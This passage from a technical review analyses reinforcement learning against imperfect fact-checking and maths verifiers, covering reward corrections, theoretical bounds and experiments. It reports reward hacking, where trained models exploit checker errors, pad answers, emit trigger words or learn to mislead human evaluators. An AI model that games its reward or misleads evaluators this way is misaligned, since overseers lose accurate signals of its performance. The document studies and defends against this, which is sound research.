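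Group normalization no longer cancels the correction, because the correction now shifts and scales rewards differently for answers in the same group. For example, a group might contain one accepted and one rejected answer of each type, date and anecdote. Without correction, both accepted answers have an advantage of +1 and both rejected answers have −1. With correction by type, the advantages are +0.89 for the accepted date, −0.17 for the rejected date, +0.85 for the accepted anecdote and −1.57 for the rejected anecdote.

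Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, can magnify small differences between corrected values. Suppose a group contains two dates and two anecdotes, and the tool accepts all four answers. The corrected values differ by only 0.045, but normalization turns them into +1 for the dates and −1 for the anecdotes. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by a fixed number avoids this and preserves the direction of the average gradient.

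Correcting the reward separately for each claim type makes it noisier for types where J is small. To tell with 95% confidence that dates are more accurate than anecdotes, a developer would need about 75 corrected verdicts for each type, compared with about 18 from a perfect tool. If J is zero for some type, the tool's verdicts on that type contain no information about truth, and the correction formula is undefined.

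When error rates are constant, a wrong estimate changes only the size of the update, because a baseline removes the constant it adds. When rates differ by type of claim, a wrong estimate for one type gives that type a bonus or a penalty. In the example, a developer who estimated ρ0 for anecdotes at 0.30, half its real value, would still get a lower average corrected reward for anecdotes (0.73) than for dates (0.80). So a rough estimate for each type can be more useful than a precise one for all claims together.

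Rewards can also be corrected with one number per claim type, the tool's bias, which a hand-checked sample can measure without separate estimates of ρ0 and ρ1. The bias is the share of claims the tool accepts minus the share that are true, which is −0.11 for dates and +0.275 for anecdotes. Subtracting it from every reward for that type makes the type's average reward equal its accuracy. Hand-checking about 100 claims per type would measure the bias to within 0.10 with 95% confidence.

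This simpler method corrects the comparison between types, but learning within each type still slows by the factor J(z). The developer also has to repeat the measurement as the policy improves, because the excess reward changes with the policy's accuracy even if the tool's error rates stay the same. The excess equals ρ0(z)·(1 − p(z)) − ρ1(z)·p(z), where p(z) is the share of true claims.

Either method corrects only for differences between claim types that someone has defined and measured. If the tool accepts 30% of false anecdotes about scientists and 90% of those about actors, using one error rate for all anecdotes does not correct for the difference between the two groups.

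### Why pooled rates can fail

A correction with one pair of rates has the form a·r + b, where a is positive as long as the estimated J is. The average corrected reward for a type is then a times its share of accepted claims, plus b, so the type with the larger share always gets the higher reward. In the example, anecdotes get the higher reward because their share is 0.775, against 0.69 for the other type. Making the pooled rates more accurate or updating them more often can't reverse this order.

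The table shows this with the exact pooled rates for an even mix of dates and anecdotes.

| | Dates | Anecdotes | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Share accepted | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.73 |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Corrected by type | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The pooled correction recovers the policy's average accuracy exactly but puts the two types in the wrong order. It also raises the false advantage of anecdotes from 0.085 to 0.19, because it divides by J̄.

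If the policy switches entirely to anecdotes, its accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.50. With the original pooled rates, the corrected reward rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so accuracy would appear to the developer to have improved. Pooled rates measured again after the switch would give the correct average of 0.50. But the corrected reward would still be higher for anecdotes than for dates, so training would not undo the change.

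The same failure affects the other methods that use only the verdict. Forward correction subtracts a constant from the verdict, which doesn't change which type of answer scores higher on average. In standard GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on its type only through its verdict, and the other answers in the group are independent draws, so the type that the checker accepts more often has the higher average advantage. The expected reward also loses its robustness, which depended on noise adding the same ρ0 whatever the policy did.

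Training on the raw verdicts still has some good effects. At an even mix, the gradient rewards three possible changes as follows:

| Change in the policy | Perfect tool | Raw verdicts | Corrected with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anecdotes, fewer dates | −0.30 | +0.085 | +0.19 |
| Higher accuracy on dates | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| Higher accuracy on anecdotes | +0.50 | +0.175 | +0.39 |

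Each number is the change in average reward per unit change in the share of anecdotes or in accuracy on one type. Accuracy improves within both types while the mix of types gets worse, so the overall result depends on which changes the policy can make most easily. Switching from dates to anecdotes is probably easier than learning new facts about thousands of people.

### When every true claim outscores every false one

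A useful guarantee does survive without any knowledge of the types. Suppose the largest ρ0 of any type and the largest ρ1 of any type satisfy

max ρ0(z) + max ρ1(z) < 1

A true claim is accepted with probability at least 1 − max ρ1, and a false one with probability at most max ρ0. If the first bound is greater than the second, every true claim has a higher average reward than every false claim, even one of a different type. If each prompt also has at least one true answer and the policy can choose any answer, the policy with the highest average reward makes only true claims.

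This *separation condition* is stricter than requiring J to be positive for each type. A tool might accept 60% of false claims and reject 10% of true claims of one type, with the two rates swapped for another type. J is then 0.3 for both types, but the two maxima add up to 1.2. The tool accepts false claims of the first type more often than true claims of the second (60% versus 40%).

The example with dates and anecdotes meets the condition, since 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. A true date passes 85% of the time and a false anecdote 60%. Training still favours anecdotes, because a policy without the relevant facts can control the type of claim it makes but not whether the claim is true. Its options are a date with an 80% chance of being true and an anecdote with a 50% chance.

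The condition therefore protects a policy that knows the answers or sees the same prompts often enough to memorize which answers pass. It offers little protection on new prompts about unfamiliar people, where the policy may depend more on what it has learned about types than on particular facts.

The policy favours the more accurate of two types of claim only if the difference in accuracy is larger than the difference in excess reward. Here the accuracies differ by 0.30 and the excess rewards by 0.385. With the same error rates, training would favour dates only if more than 90.6% of them were true.

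### Why classifiers are easier to protect

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan study classifiers trained on labels whose error rates vary between examples. They assume that the two error rates, ρ0 and ρ1, sum to less than 1 for every example, so every label carries some information. If the two rates are also equal within each example, the best classifier is the same as with correct labels, however much the shared rate varies between examples.

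They also show that a classifier's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier, is at most

1 / (1 − 2 × the highest rate)

times its excess error on the noisy labels. As more data brings the excess error on noisy labels to zero, the excess error on correct labels goes to zero too.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to a policy, which compares claims with one another. A classifier only decides whether each claim is more likely true or false, so it only needs the noise to leave the chance of a "true" label on the correct side of one half. Suppose one claim has a 90% chance of being true and both its error rates are 0.4, while another has a 70% chance and both its error rates are 0.05. The tool accepts the first with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.68. The classifier correctly judges both more likely true than false, but the policy learns to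 prefer the second claim, even though it is less likely to be true.

Menon and colleagues prove that this kind of noise preserves only the threshold of one half. Recovering any other threshold, such as accepting claims at a 90% chance of being true or higher, requires knowing the error rate for each example.

They do prove a result about ranking, which is closer to what a policy needs. Noisy labels keep examples in the right order, even when ρ0 and ρ1 differ, if two conditions hold. Errors must be most common where the truth is most uncertain and become rarer as claims become more clearly true or false, and ρ1 − ρ0 must never increase as claims become more likely to be true. They consider this pattern reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder examples. A fact-checker can easily violate it, because it may accept most invented anecdotes even though they are almost certainly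 false.

The theory also assumes that the distribution of examples is fixed and only the labels change. Reinforcement learning changes that distribution with every update, so a rare type with a high ρ0 can become common.

### Experiments with errors that vary

**Errors that depend on format.** Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on errors that varied with the format of a mathematical answer. The false-positive rate was 0.2 for every format, but the false-negative rate was 0.05 for standard formats and 0.45 for risky ones, such as answers without the required box. A hash of the problem source, the reference answer and the response determined whether each verdict was flipped, so an identical response to the same problem always got the same verdict. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average scores on six benchmarks, in per cent.

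| Training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Noisy rewards, uncorrected | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

With one attempt, the corrected models scored close to the 31.6 that the same model reached with the ordinary rule-based checker and no injected noise. The corrections can therefore work in practice even when their assumption of constant error rates is false.

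The violation is mild, though. All formats had the same ρ0, so false answers were no more likely to pass in one format than in another. A policy could raise its reward by switching to a standard format, which doesn't reduce accuracy and makes the verdicts more reliable. The noise also meets the separation condition, since 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, which is below 1.

Correcting for error rates also does not easily explain the size of the improvement. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so uncorrected training should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell. The correction used a single pair of error rates, so it could not adjust for differences between formats. As in the experiments with constant noise, the corrected runs also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, which may account for much of the difference.

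*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* contains a much harder test, because its wrong reference answers were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang screened these answers with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual checks, which left 12,769 mathematics problems.

When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so its ρ1 is 1. If the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer, ρ0 is above zero and J is negative. This violates both the separation condition and the weaker requirement that J be positive for each prompt.

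When half the problems had wrong references, none of five alternatives to GRPO, including forward correction, beat it by more than 2 percentage points on all benchmarks at once. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. The algebra predicts this for forward correction, because subtracting a constant cannot reverse the reward on half the problems. The experiment did not include backward correction, but it has the same limitation when it uses a single pair of error rates.

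When every reference was wrong, the model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references, because it could earn rewards without learning anything new. The paper calls this a confirmation bias loop. A fact-checker could create a similar loop if it had learned the same misconceptions as the policy from similar text.

The team found the same weakness with natural errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Forward correction did not consistently improve on GRPO, and it did significantly worse on one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

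**Errors within a group.** The correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on answers to the same problem comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, in which Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model. The correlation varied a great deal with the form of the answer:

| Form of answer | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Units written as text | 0.00 |
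| Extra space at the end | 0.09 |
| Fractions | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expressions | 0.59 |
| Intervals and tuples | 0.66 |
| Square roots | 0.69 |

Xin points out that the result does not refute the independence that the corrections assume, because differences in problem difficulty may explain part of it.

Clustering can even help training. If all eight answers are square roots and so face the same error rates, the group belongs to the mild case in which rates depend only on the prompt. Groups that mix types with different rates are the dangerous ones. Xin also calculated the advantages under four versions of the rule-based checker. Switching between two versions reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. However, all four versions could share errors that the comparison would miss, and Xin ran no training. Open-ended factual prompts probably mix types more often than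 mathematics problems do, because a mathematics problem largely determines the form of its answer.

Xin's results also suggest choosing the checker by type instead of correcting the reward by type. Measured against human labels, a checker with numerical tolerance was best for small numbers and fractions, while a language model was best for symbolic expressions. Using the best checker for each type gave 97.1% accuracy but covered only 56% of the labelled answers. Xin chose the checkers using the same labels that measured their accuracy, so accuracy may be lower on new answers.

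No published experiment seems to let a policy choose between claim types with different false-positive rates and then correct the reward by type. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested backward or forward correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. They also say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for such errors in GRPO. The calculations above describe only the average gradient at one moment, not how a policy and its error rates change over a training run.

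### Guarantees that assume little

A 2017 negative result by Everitt and colleagues limits which guarantees can hold for every pattern of errors. A developer who doesn't know the types might want such a guarantee. Dates and anecdotes might have the accuracies and error rates in the example, or the tool might be perfect, with 69% of dates and 77.5% of anecdotes true. The tool accepts 69% of dates and 77.5% of anecdotes in both cases, so no learner can use those shares to tell which case it is in, even though dates are the better choice in the first case and anecdotes in the second.

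A learner that always chooses anecdotes loses 0.30 in the first world, and one that always chooses dates loses 0.085 in the second. Choosing dates 78% of the time loses 0.066 in either world, and no method of learning from these verdicts can guarantee a smaller loss in both.

Everitt and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the problem. The first is to give the learner richer data about the true reward, which here could mean hand-checked claims. The second is to choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Randomness limits how far the policy can move towards the tool's errors. Suppose a policy samples only from the half of its original claims with the highest rewards. It can then make any particular claim at most twice as often as before, so false claims that the tool accepts can at most double as a share of its output. Gupta and Joshi add that, according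 to the same theory, a few corrupted states can cause nearly the worst possible loss.

**A corruption budget.** Another approach limits the total amount of error instead of its pattern. Let the error on a response be its average observed reward minus its true reward. This is ρ0(z) for a false claim and −ρ1(z) for a true one. The *error width* is the difference between the largest and smallest error among the possible responses to a prompt. Adding up the widths over all training prompts gives a corruption budget. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best response. Since the errors on any two responses to a prompt differ by at most the width,

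true regret ≤ observed regret + corruption budget

This bound is useful when errors affect only a few prompts. Suppose an attacker edits web pages so that the tool accepts a falsehood and rejects the truth on 500 of 100,000 prompts, and the tool is correct on the rest. The width is 2 on each affected prompt, so the budget is 1,000, or 0.01 per prompt. For the tool in the earlier example, the width is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 on every prompt, so the bound allows an extra loss of 0.75 per prompt. That is too large to be useful, and more training does not reduce it.

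**A bound from the KL divergence.** A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot make much use of the tool's errors. Any increase in the average observed reward is the increase in true reward plus the change in average error. The change in average error is at most the error width times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to √(KL/2). Therefore

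true gain ≥ observed gain − width × √(KL/2)

With a width of 0.75 and a KL divergence of 0.08, the subtracted term is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the share of accepted claims rises by 0.20, accuracy must have risen by at least 0.05. If the share rises by 0.10, accuracy may have fallen by up to 0.05.

The bound is loose in this example. Suppose the policy starts with an even mix and can change only its share of anecdotes, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1. The best policy for this objective then gives anecdotes 70% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Acceptance rises by 0.017 and accuracy falls by 0.06, whereas the bound allows accuracy to fall by up to about 0.135. At β = 0.001, the weight Cai and colleagues use, the policy would give almost nothing but anecdotes.

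The bound becomes useless for large changes. At a KL divergence of 2, it subtracts the full width of 0.75, which is the most that the average error could change. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so an answer of 200 tokens reaches 2 if the average divergence per token is 0.01. Much of that change may affect style rather than truth, but the bound counts all of it. The bound also subtracts something for random errors that do not change the direction of learning. For example, a tool with constant error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 makes only such errors, yet has a width of 0.3.

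The table lists the main guarantees and whether a developer can rely on them for a fact-checker.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Verdict for a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| The average gradient is J times the true one | Constant rates, J above zero | Fails if the policy can switch between types |
| True answers to a prompt have a higher average reward than false ones | Rates depend only on the prompt, J above zero for each prompt | Roughly holds for narrow questions, but fails on common myths |
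| Correction by type gives the true gradient | Known rates for each type, J(z) not zero | Holds for types that somebody has measured |
| Pooled correction gives the right average accuracy | Rates measured on the policy's current claims | Useful for monitoring, but unsafe as a reward |
| The best policy makes only true claims | Separation condition, and a policy free to choose any answer | Weak when the policy doesn't know the facts |
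| The best classifier stays the same | Both rates equal and below one half for each claim | Does not cover the choice between claims |
| Extra regret is at most the corruption budget | None, but the budget must be small | Useful against isolated tampering only |
| The true gain is close to the observed gain | Known error width, small KL divergence | Holds for small changes to the policy |

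## When the model learns what the tool wrongly accepts

A fact-checking tool's overall error rates depend on which claims the policy makes, so they change as the policy learns. When the tool accepts a false claim, training makes similar claims more common. In the earlier example of dates and anecdotes, if the share of anecdotes grew from 10% to 90%, the tool's overall ρ0 would rise from 17% to 58%, even though its rates for each type stayed the same. The share of accepted claims would rise from 70% to 77% while accuracy fell from 77% to 53%, and a correction based on the starting error rates would hide the fall.

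Researchers call this *reward hacking*: the policy's reward rises while its performance on the real task falls. The policy can do this without intent, by repeating what earned a reward.

### How the share of accepted errors grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a tool that accepts every true answer and some false ones. Let p be the share of answers that the tool accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are false. Accuracy is then p(1 − q). Training on the verdicts raises p but can move q in either direction, and accuracy falls whenever

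p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the accuracy lost as false answers make up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the tool accepts more answers.

To find out when q grows, the paper sorts answers into true ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient, q grows when

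(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, *leakage*, is positive when the changes that favour true answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over true answers. A more detailed style might have both effects if it brings out facts the model knows and also encourages made-up claims that the tool can't contradict. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with q because accepted errors supply more of the gradient as they become more common, and this creates the feedback loop.

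The simplest policy has one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each answer. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so q grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already false. This is because true answers and accepted errors compete for probability, and the more common kind gains it. In a language model, answers share parameters, so leakage can be positive and q can grow from a much lower starting point.

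Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the training record whether some accepted answers are false, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients look statistically the same either way. They also prove that no adjustment based only on that record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing true answers in some cases. The proofs allow any pattern of true and false answers that fits the verdicts, so outside knowledge can help by ruling some patterns out. For example, if the tool accepts two different birth years for the same person, at least one must be wrong.

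### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied the loop using addition and subtraction of three to six decimal numbers, where they could compute the true reward for every answer. They built errors into an exact checker and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new questions.

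Some errors were random and others were systematic. One checker rejected correct answers in a common format. Another accepted wrong answers within 10% of the correct result. Two more accepted any answer containing a particular word, either a polite opening or a term linked to code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Checker's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
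|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Random, ρ0 = 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random, ρ1 = 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts near misses | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts the polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts the code-related word | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a *delay*, the true reward lags behind that of the ideal run but ends up close to it. OLMo with random false negatives fits this definition only loosely, because it was still 13.5 points short at the end. In a *plateau*, the true reward rises and then stops at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

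With near misses, ρ0 rose to almost 1 by about step 50, and nearly every answer then earned the full reward. Training plateaued because rewards within a group differed too little for the model to learn from them.

The collapse had a different cause. With the code-related word, the model started writing computer code instead of doing the sum, and then gave an arbitrary number as its answer. The polite word caused less harm because the model could open with it and still calculate correctly.

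To predict which outcome an error would cause, the team defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*: the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are correct more often than others. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

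| Phrase's initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones disappeared as the model learned to add. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct answers, even when they were rare at first, and caused a plateau.

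Gupta and Joshi summarize this result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and the product fits these four runs badly. From the lowest product to the highest, the final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68, so the phrase with the highest reward has a slightly negative product. It seems better to consider separately how common the trigger is and whether it occurs with correct answers.

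**Triggers that work only some of the time.** When the checker accepted the code-related word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, and training was close to ideal. These results apply only to the trigger that had caused collapse. The errors that had caused plateaus were less harmful at lower probabilities, but still did some harm.

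A likely reason is that a model that learns to add can get a reward of almost 1 per answer, far more than the 0.5 it would get from the trigger. With a fact-checker, correct answers may not have this advantage. If a policy has learned little about an obscure person, inventing an anecdote that passes 60% of the time may give it the highest expected reward.

The initial error rates did not predict the damage well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer had a lower initial ρ0 than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors push every answer in the same direction. A fact-checker that missed exaggerations but caught understatements would have a similar bias.

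False negatives did much less harm, even when ρ1 was close to 1 at the start. When one checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that caused errors in the language detector. Both could then learn arithmetic. A policy can get around false negatives like these only if it has another way to give a true answer that the checker will accept. If a fact-checker rejected every claim about some subject, the policy would learn nothing from the verdicts on that subject.

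The main results held across three random seeds, two other algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they depended on the starting model. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the code-related word, so it never triggered that error. The same model mostly collapsed when the checker accepted near misses. All the experiments used one arithmetic task with errors the researchers invented, so they show what can happen with a fact-checker but not how often it will.

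### The structure of errors and their rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a tool's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Some papers call an imperfect verifier good enough and others call noisy data destructive because they studied different kinds of error.

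The claim describes past experiments convincingly but is less useful for prediction. The survey calls a false positive "exploitable" if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, and a developer may not know whether it can until training is over. In one study the survey cites, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

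The evidence is also narrow. Most of it comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies use a Qwen model. Few policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The survey therefore compares the direction of effects, not their size.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) keeps the false-positive rate fixed, varies how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer, and finds that sharing can suppress or amplify reward hacking. This matters for fact-checking tools because a tendency to accept vague statements would affect thousands of prompts, while one bad web page might affect only one.

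*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every response. One weakened verifier tested only whether the reasons in an answer were sufficient. Training against it led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the policy learned to pad its answers. A second overly lenient verifier did more harm.

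Few studies measure a tool's natural error rates as training proceeds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close, using judges that mark medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Gupta and Joshi took the criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training and measured the share that a panel of stronger models rejected. With a weak judge on medical answers, that share rose from 39% to 65%, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

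Another study in the survey tested a verifier without reference answers on the output of increasingly strong models. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%, so ρ0 rose from 0.32 to 0.83. But the study compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. For verifiers that do have reference answers, Gupta and Joshi regard rising error rates as a hypothesis.

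Human judges can have the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on question answering and programming with an imperfect reward, and afterwards human evaluators wrongly approved incorrect work more often. For comparison, the team also trained models on a reward for correctness alone. Those models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, because their explanations were less convincing than those of the models rewarded for approval.

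### What happens with factuality rewards

A policy rewarded by a fact-checker can raise its reward by making false claims that the tool accepts or by making true claims that nobody wanted. The two are easy to confuse, but only the first involves an error by the tool. Most of the published evidence concerns the second.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with VeriScore verdicts. When asked about Leon Wildes in an early experiment, the model identified him as an immigration lawyer and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Every claim may have deserved acceptance, but the answer was nearly useless.

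Their full reward for a response with S supported claims out of T is

S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less than the one before. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. Precision is the percentage of claims that VeriScore rates as supported, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

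| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

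Rewarding precision alone made answers more factual but less useful. The answers contained fewer claims in total but more supported ones, so this run doesn't show the much shorter, less detailed answers that the paper's introduction warns such a reward produces. One possible reason is the +1 in the reward's denominator, which favours longer answers.

Adding the detail term without the relevance term produced the best precision and the worst win rate, because the model had learned to include general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward instead raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. The team's main model uses precision and relevance but no detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims.

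Some of these gains may come from gaming VeriScore. The team used different language models inside the tool for training and testing, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because both versions follow the same procedure. No humans checked the results. The paper cites an estimate that human checking costs $4 per response.

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that their binary reward, which checks for contradictions, is harder to game than a continuous score. This is plausible because a model can raise a score based on the share of supported claims without fixing any errors. An answer with one error in five claims can rise from 0.8 to 0.9 if the model adds five safe facts. Under the binary reward, the same answer gets 0 until the error is gone, and adding facts can only increase the risk of another error.

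The team gives two more reasons. The checker reads the whole response at once, so the policy can't exploit how a tool splits text into claims. The checker also looks only for contradictions, so when the search results are irrelevant, every answer in a group usually gets the same reward, which produces no update instead of a random one.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, where the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. The developers stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. It is unclear how this rule applied to the VeriScore run, whose AlpacaEval score fell by 23%.

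The biographies suggest that the policy did not produce more inventions that no page mentions, even though a tool that only checks for contradictions should be weak against them. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as wrong, so a shift towards inventions would have increased the number of wrong claims.

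Further tests show that neither half of the design is enough alone. VeriScore was still sensitive to style after a threshold turned it into a yes-or-no reward. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led to correct but less relevant statements. When the same checker gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

The binary reward can also favor answers that say very little, because they are unlikely to contradict anything. In one test with a KL weight of 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the weight prevented this. The team's main 8-billion-parameter model did not have this problem at the lower weight, so the safe weight may depend on the model.

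**A less favourable comparison.** *Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines for its own method and found little difference between them. Its scores combine precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
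| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward helped much on the two smaller Qwen models, which Chen, Asai and colleagues had trained. The large gains in the original tests may depend on details of the training setup, although teams often tune their own method more carefully than their baselines, and this score differs from the one in the original work.

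Both sets of factuality experiments relied on automatic evaluation. They therefore can't show whether the tools' own error rates rose as the policies changed.

### Countermeasures

Most countermeasures come from work on mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, and all seven involve mathematics, logic or programming. Of the methods below, only reliability weighting has a published test in which a fact-checking model supplied the rewards.

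**Auditing current claims.** People can detect drift most directly by checking a small sample of accepted claims at regular intervals. In the example with dates and anecdotes, the false share of accepted claims would rise from about 6% to 35%, so an audit of 50 would find about three false claims at the start and 18 at the end. Fifty claims are too few to estimate ρ0 well, but enough to show the rise, as long as they come from the current policy.

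**Trusted labels during training.** Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one in some training steps. Doing this in one step out of ten was enough to delay learning where it had previously plateaued. Preventing the collapse required the exact checker in every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

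Human labels would make this expensive for a fact-checker. In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses per step, people would have to label 12,800 responses to cover every tenth step, or 64,000 to cover every second step. At $4 per response, that would cost about $51,000 or $256,000.

Moya and colleagues use fewer labels. They audit some of the responses the tool accepted and use the results to correct the gradient, making true answers more likely and accepted errors less likely. The correction works only if it outweighs the effect of the tool's reward. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy fell during ordinary training and rose when they added the correction.

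Which problems get trusted labels can matter as much as how many do. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that graded their own answers. In that study, trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the developers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

In the study of medical and scientific criteria, using a stronger judge stopped the rise in wrongly credited criteria. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% but cost substantially more to run. It couldn't fix the criteria themselves, and according to Gupta and Joshi, judges who did not use the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better fact-checker would likewise still accept claims that are true but irrelevant.

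A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test set doesn't always lead to better training. One mathematical verifier in the survey was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another system passed some answers from a rule-based checker to a model, which added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

Developers can also harden a judge by searching for inputs that fool it and training it to reject them. In one mathematical experiment in the survey, this cut false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42 across ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found inputs that still fooled the hardened judges 9–31% of the time, so the search and retraining have to continue. The test used one policy and one judge.

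**A second check on accepted claims.** If a second tool reviews everything the first one accepts, a false claim must get past both. If their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is the product of their individual rates. In the example, a second tool with ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1 would lower the false-positive rate for anecdotes from 0.60 to 0.12. It would also raise the false-negative rates for both types, but dates would now pass 61% of the time and anecdotes 49%, so training would favour dates, the more accurate type.

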